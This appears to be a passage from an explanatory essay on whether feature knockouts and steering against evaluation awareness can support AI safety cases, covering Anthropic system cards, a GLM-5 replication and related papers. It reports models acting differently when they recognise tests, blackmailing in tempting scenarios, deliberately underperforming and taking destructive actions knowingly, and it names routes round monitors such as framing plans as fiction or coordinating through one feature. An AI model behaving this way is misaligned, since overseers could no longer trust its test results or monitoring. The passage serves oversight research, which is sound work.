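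The number of test models also limits the claim. If they were a random sample of the misaligned models that could arise, and the feature proved necessary in all of them, 14 models would be enough for 95% confidence that it is necessary in at least 80% of such models ($0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$). The same confidence that it is necessary in at least 99.9% would require 2,995 models. The AuditBench collection, which Anthropic released in March 2026 to test auditing methods, contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors.

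Researchers can't draw a random sample of future misaligned models, so they build test models, often with similar methods. As a result, 56 test models may amount to far fewer independent cases.

The condition about optimization guards against features that pass the test by chance during a long search. If ablating an irrelevant feature had a 10% chance of stopping the sabotage in each test model, a search through 100,000 such features would find about one that appeared necessary in all of five independent models. A researcher who chose a feature in advance for its meaning would probably not have chosen that one.

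The second commenter doubted that anyone would find a feature that met both conditions, and worried that such a feature might produce too many false alarms. A stranger possibility was that capable test models could coordinate to route their attempts through one feature so that researchers would trust the wrong alarm.

### Finding a feature that almost never activates

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises a separate difficulty with the second step. A feature of high concern must almost never activate in normal use, or the developer would have to keep withdrawing the model. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, so researchers have to find the feature outside normal use.

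Researchers could examine the model as it was before safety training, record its internal values as it processes transcripts of harmful behavior that it didn't write, or prompt or perturb it into behaving badly. Each option depends on the feature meaning the same thing when the deployed model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

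Less alarming features are easier to find and test. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman. Researchers could use such cases to find a deception feature, then test whether it also activates when the model lies about a flaw in some code.

A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem. It suggested that a combination of features might work where no single feature does, such as a feature for harmful intent being active while features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are inactive. This could reduce false alarms, but it would also give a model another way to escape detection, by framing its own plans as fiction.

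### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Grosse's sketch also proposes steering features to find out whether a model behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. Developers have since done this with real models. A model's recognition that it is being tested is usually called evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on testing released with that model, explains that models rarely do anything harmful after stating that they are in a test. Researchers could discard those runs, but that wouldn't help if a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

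Before suppressing anything, Anthropic looked for signs that training had strengthened this recognition. Researchers compared feature activity in an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and the final version. A feature for fake or suspicious content showed the largest increase on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. It also ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. For the artificial scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have produced the result. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary documents, the control.

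A second method exaggerated the difference between two versions of the model. If $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the versions give each possible next token, researchers sampled text from

$$z = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the new model, and at $\alpha = -1$ the old one. If a word scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, it scores 4 at $\alpha = 1$. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the exaggerated version identified scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its response. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked through emails about a plan to split up the system it was running and didn't mention a test. The exaggerated version remarked that someone seemed to have designed the situation to put pressure on it.

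Anthropic then steered Sonnet 4.5 against internal directions associated with evaluation awareness, which knocks out a belief rather than a skill. This could increase misaligned behavior, by an amount that depended on the scenario and the direction. The model mostly became more willing to comply with harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was pursuing its own goals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that the model mentioned tests much less often.

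Even under the worst suppression that Anthropic tried, Sonnet 4.5 showed no more misalignment than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the new model's improvement on these tests.

This conclusion is sensible for the interventions tried, but weaker as a limit on how much awareness of being tested matters, because it relies on the absence of a collapse. Good behavior might survive because it never depended on recognizing a test, or because the model still recognized the test through directions that the interventions didn't suppress. Self-repair creates the same ambiguity when a model keeps a skill after losing an attention head.

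The issue persists in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests, which it didn't always express.

### The bookshelf control

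In 2026, a team at UK AISI used GLM-5, a model with public weights, to repeat Anthropic's steering experiments. This account comes from an AI-generated news report, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The team followed the procedure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, steering all layers at once, and used a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. They also tracked its scores on mathematics and software tool use to check that steering hadn't broken the model.

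To make a steering vector, researchers subtract the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on a contrasting one. The targeted vectors came from contrasting descriptions of tests with descriptions of real deployment. The control vectors came from unrelated pairs, such as a sentence in which a woman puts a book on the bottom shelf and one in which she puts it on the top shelf.

The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector that targeted evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and frequently produced remarks from GLM-5 that it was in a test. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect, and sometimes the effect reversed.

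Smith concludes that this undermines the use of unrelated vectors as a baseline, but it seems to support their use. A large effect from an unrelated vector shows that the targeted vector's effect isn't specific. Researchers shouldn't assume that an unrelated vector does nothing, or use only one or two. They should test many and report how often these match the targeted vector's effect, as they would with random heads in an ordinary knockout.

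The bookshelf result shows that researchers can't infer what a vector changed from the sentences they used to make it. It doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant to blackmail. The unrelated vector changed how often the model mentioned tests, so it may have affected blackmail partly by affecting awareness.

A further result makes the rate of misbehavior hard to interpret even when it stays the same. A single vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and also make it less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention them. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, and let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the rates of blackmail with and without recognition. The overall rate is

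$$B = p\,b_1 + (1 - p)\,b_0$$

Suppose a model never commits blackmail when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes the test in 60% of runs ($p = 0.6$) and commits blackmail in half of the others ($b_0 = 0.5$), its overall blackmail rate is 20%. If steering lowers $p$ to 0.2 but also lowers $b_0$ to 0.25, the rate is still 20%. Someone who saw only the overall rate would conclude that awareness made no difference, but the rate would have doubled to 40% if steering had left $b_0$ unchanged.

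A vector could have such side effects by changing how carefully the model deliberates. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments in which steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or a perfectionist character had the opposite effect. None of these vectors targeted a belief about tests. It is unknown whether the bookshelf vector worked this way in GLM-5.

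According to Smith, the UK AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real tendency to behave better in tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. That is a fair reading. The replication covered one model and one main scenario, so it can't show how large the problem is in Claude.

### Models with a known answer

Suppression would be easier to judge if researchers already knew how the model behaves in deployment. Hua, Qin and colleagues arranged this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026). They trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment, and taught it that a certain cue always means a test. They then steered it with a vector made from the model as it was before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the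 cue was present.

The vector can't have been fitted to the implanted habit, because it came from a model that didn't have the habit yet. This is much better evidence than a change in the blackmail rate of a model whose true tendencies nobody knows. But type hints are harmless and the researchers implanted the habit, so a model that had learned to hide serious misconduct could respond differently. Researchers could also use the same setup to measure how often an unrelated vector, such as the bookshelf one, restores deployment behavior by chance.

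Other models don't all respond to suppression in the same direction. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. In some other models, steering towards awareness increased harmful behavior instead. A developer therefore can't use a result from one model in the safety case for another.

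The relevant belief may also be narrower than "this is a test". The GLM-5 team tried vectors that changed what the model believed the test was for, and early results suggested that these could be at least as effective as suppressing test awareness altogether. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to steer a model between expecting an automated grader and expecting a human one, and found that the model behaved worse when it expected the automated grader.

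Researchers can also change the test instead of the model's internal values. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. A realistic test avoids the side effects of steering, but its results cover only the situations researchers thought to include. If a realistic test and a suppression experiment agreed, the result would be more convincing than either alone, because the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

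### What a developer can claim from a knockout

Knockouts are better at refuting a safety case than at completing one. If a single test model commits sabotage while the monitored feature is ablated, step 5 of Grosse's sketch is wrong for that model. If suppressing evaluation awareness increases misconduct by more than unrelated vectors do, the developer can't take the original test score at face value. The opposite results don't rule out that the model could produce the behavior by a route nobody tested.

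Researchers can look for another route directly by keeping the feature ablated in a test model and training the model to commit sabotage without it. If brief training succeeds, at least one route to sabotage bypasses the feature. If determined teams fail repeatedly, the developer has much better grounds for relying on the feature than a list of successful knockouts would provide.

| Claim in the safety case | What the knockout contributes | What has to accompany it |
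|---|---|---|
| The model can't commit sabotage without activating feature F | F was necessary in the test models | Attempts to produce sabotage with F ablated, in varied test models built by people who don't know which feature F is |
| The model would behave as well outside a test | Good behavior survived the suppression of evaluation awareness | Evidence that the suppression worked, results for many unrelated vectors, and realistic tests |
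| The model has lost a dangerous capability | The score on a test collapsed | Relearning after removal, and other attempts to elicit the capability |

A reviewer can check the claim "Ablating F stopped sabotage in all 14 test models." If the developer goes further and writes "The model cannot commit sabotage without F," that is a prediction about a different model in situations nobody has seen, so the developer should give it a probability and explain how they arrived at that number.

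### Interpretability in published risk reports

No developer appears to have released a model based on an argument like Grosse's. The closest published document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require the report's argument to succeed, because the company had already judged that the model being assessed, Claude Opus 4, fell short of the relevant ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic published the report with reviews by an internal team and by METR, an outside evaluation group.

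*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the safety case took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe in about 60 pages. Safety researchers had expected to argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, that it is aligned, or that safeguards would contain it. Bowman found this scheme inadequate for current models, which can already do many frightening things if nobody monitors them. Knockout evidence mostly bears on alignment, so even a flawless experiment would have left much of the report's work undone.

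Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. The card includes analyses of the model's internal values in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, next to a section on whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic uses these analyses to check the behavioral tests and doesn't present them as independent proof that the model is safe.

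Given the GLM-5 results, suppression experiments can't support much more than that. They can also provide evidence against a model. Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that when it took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Behavioral tests alone might not have shown whether it had simply made a mistake.
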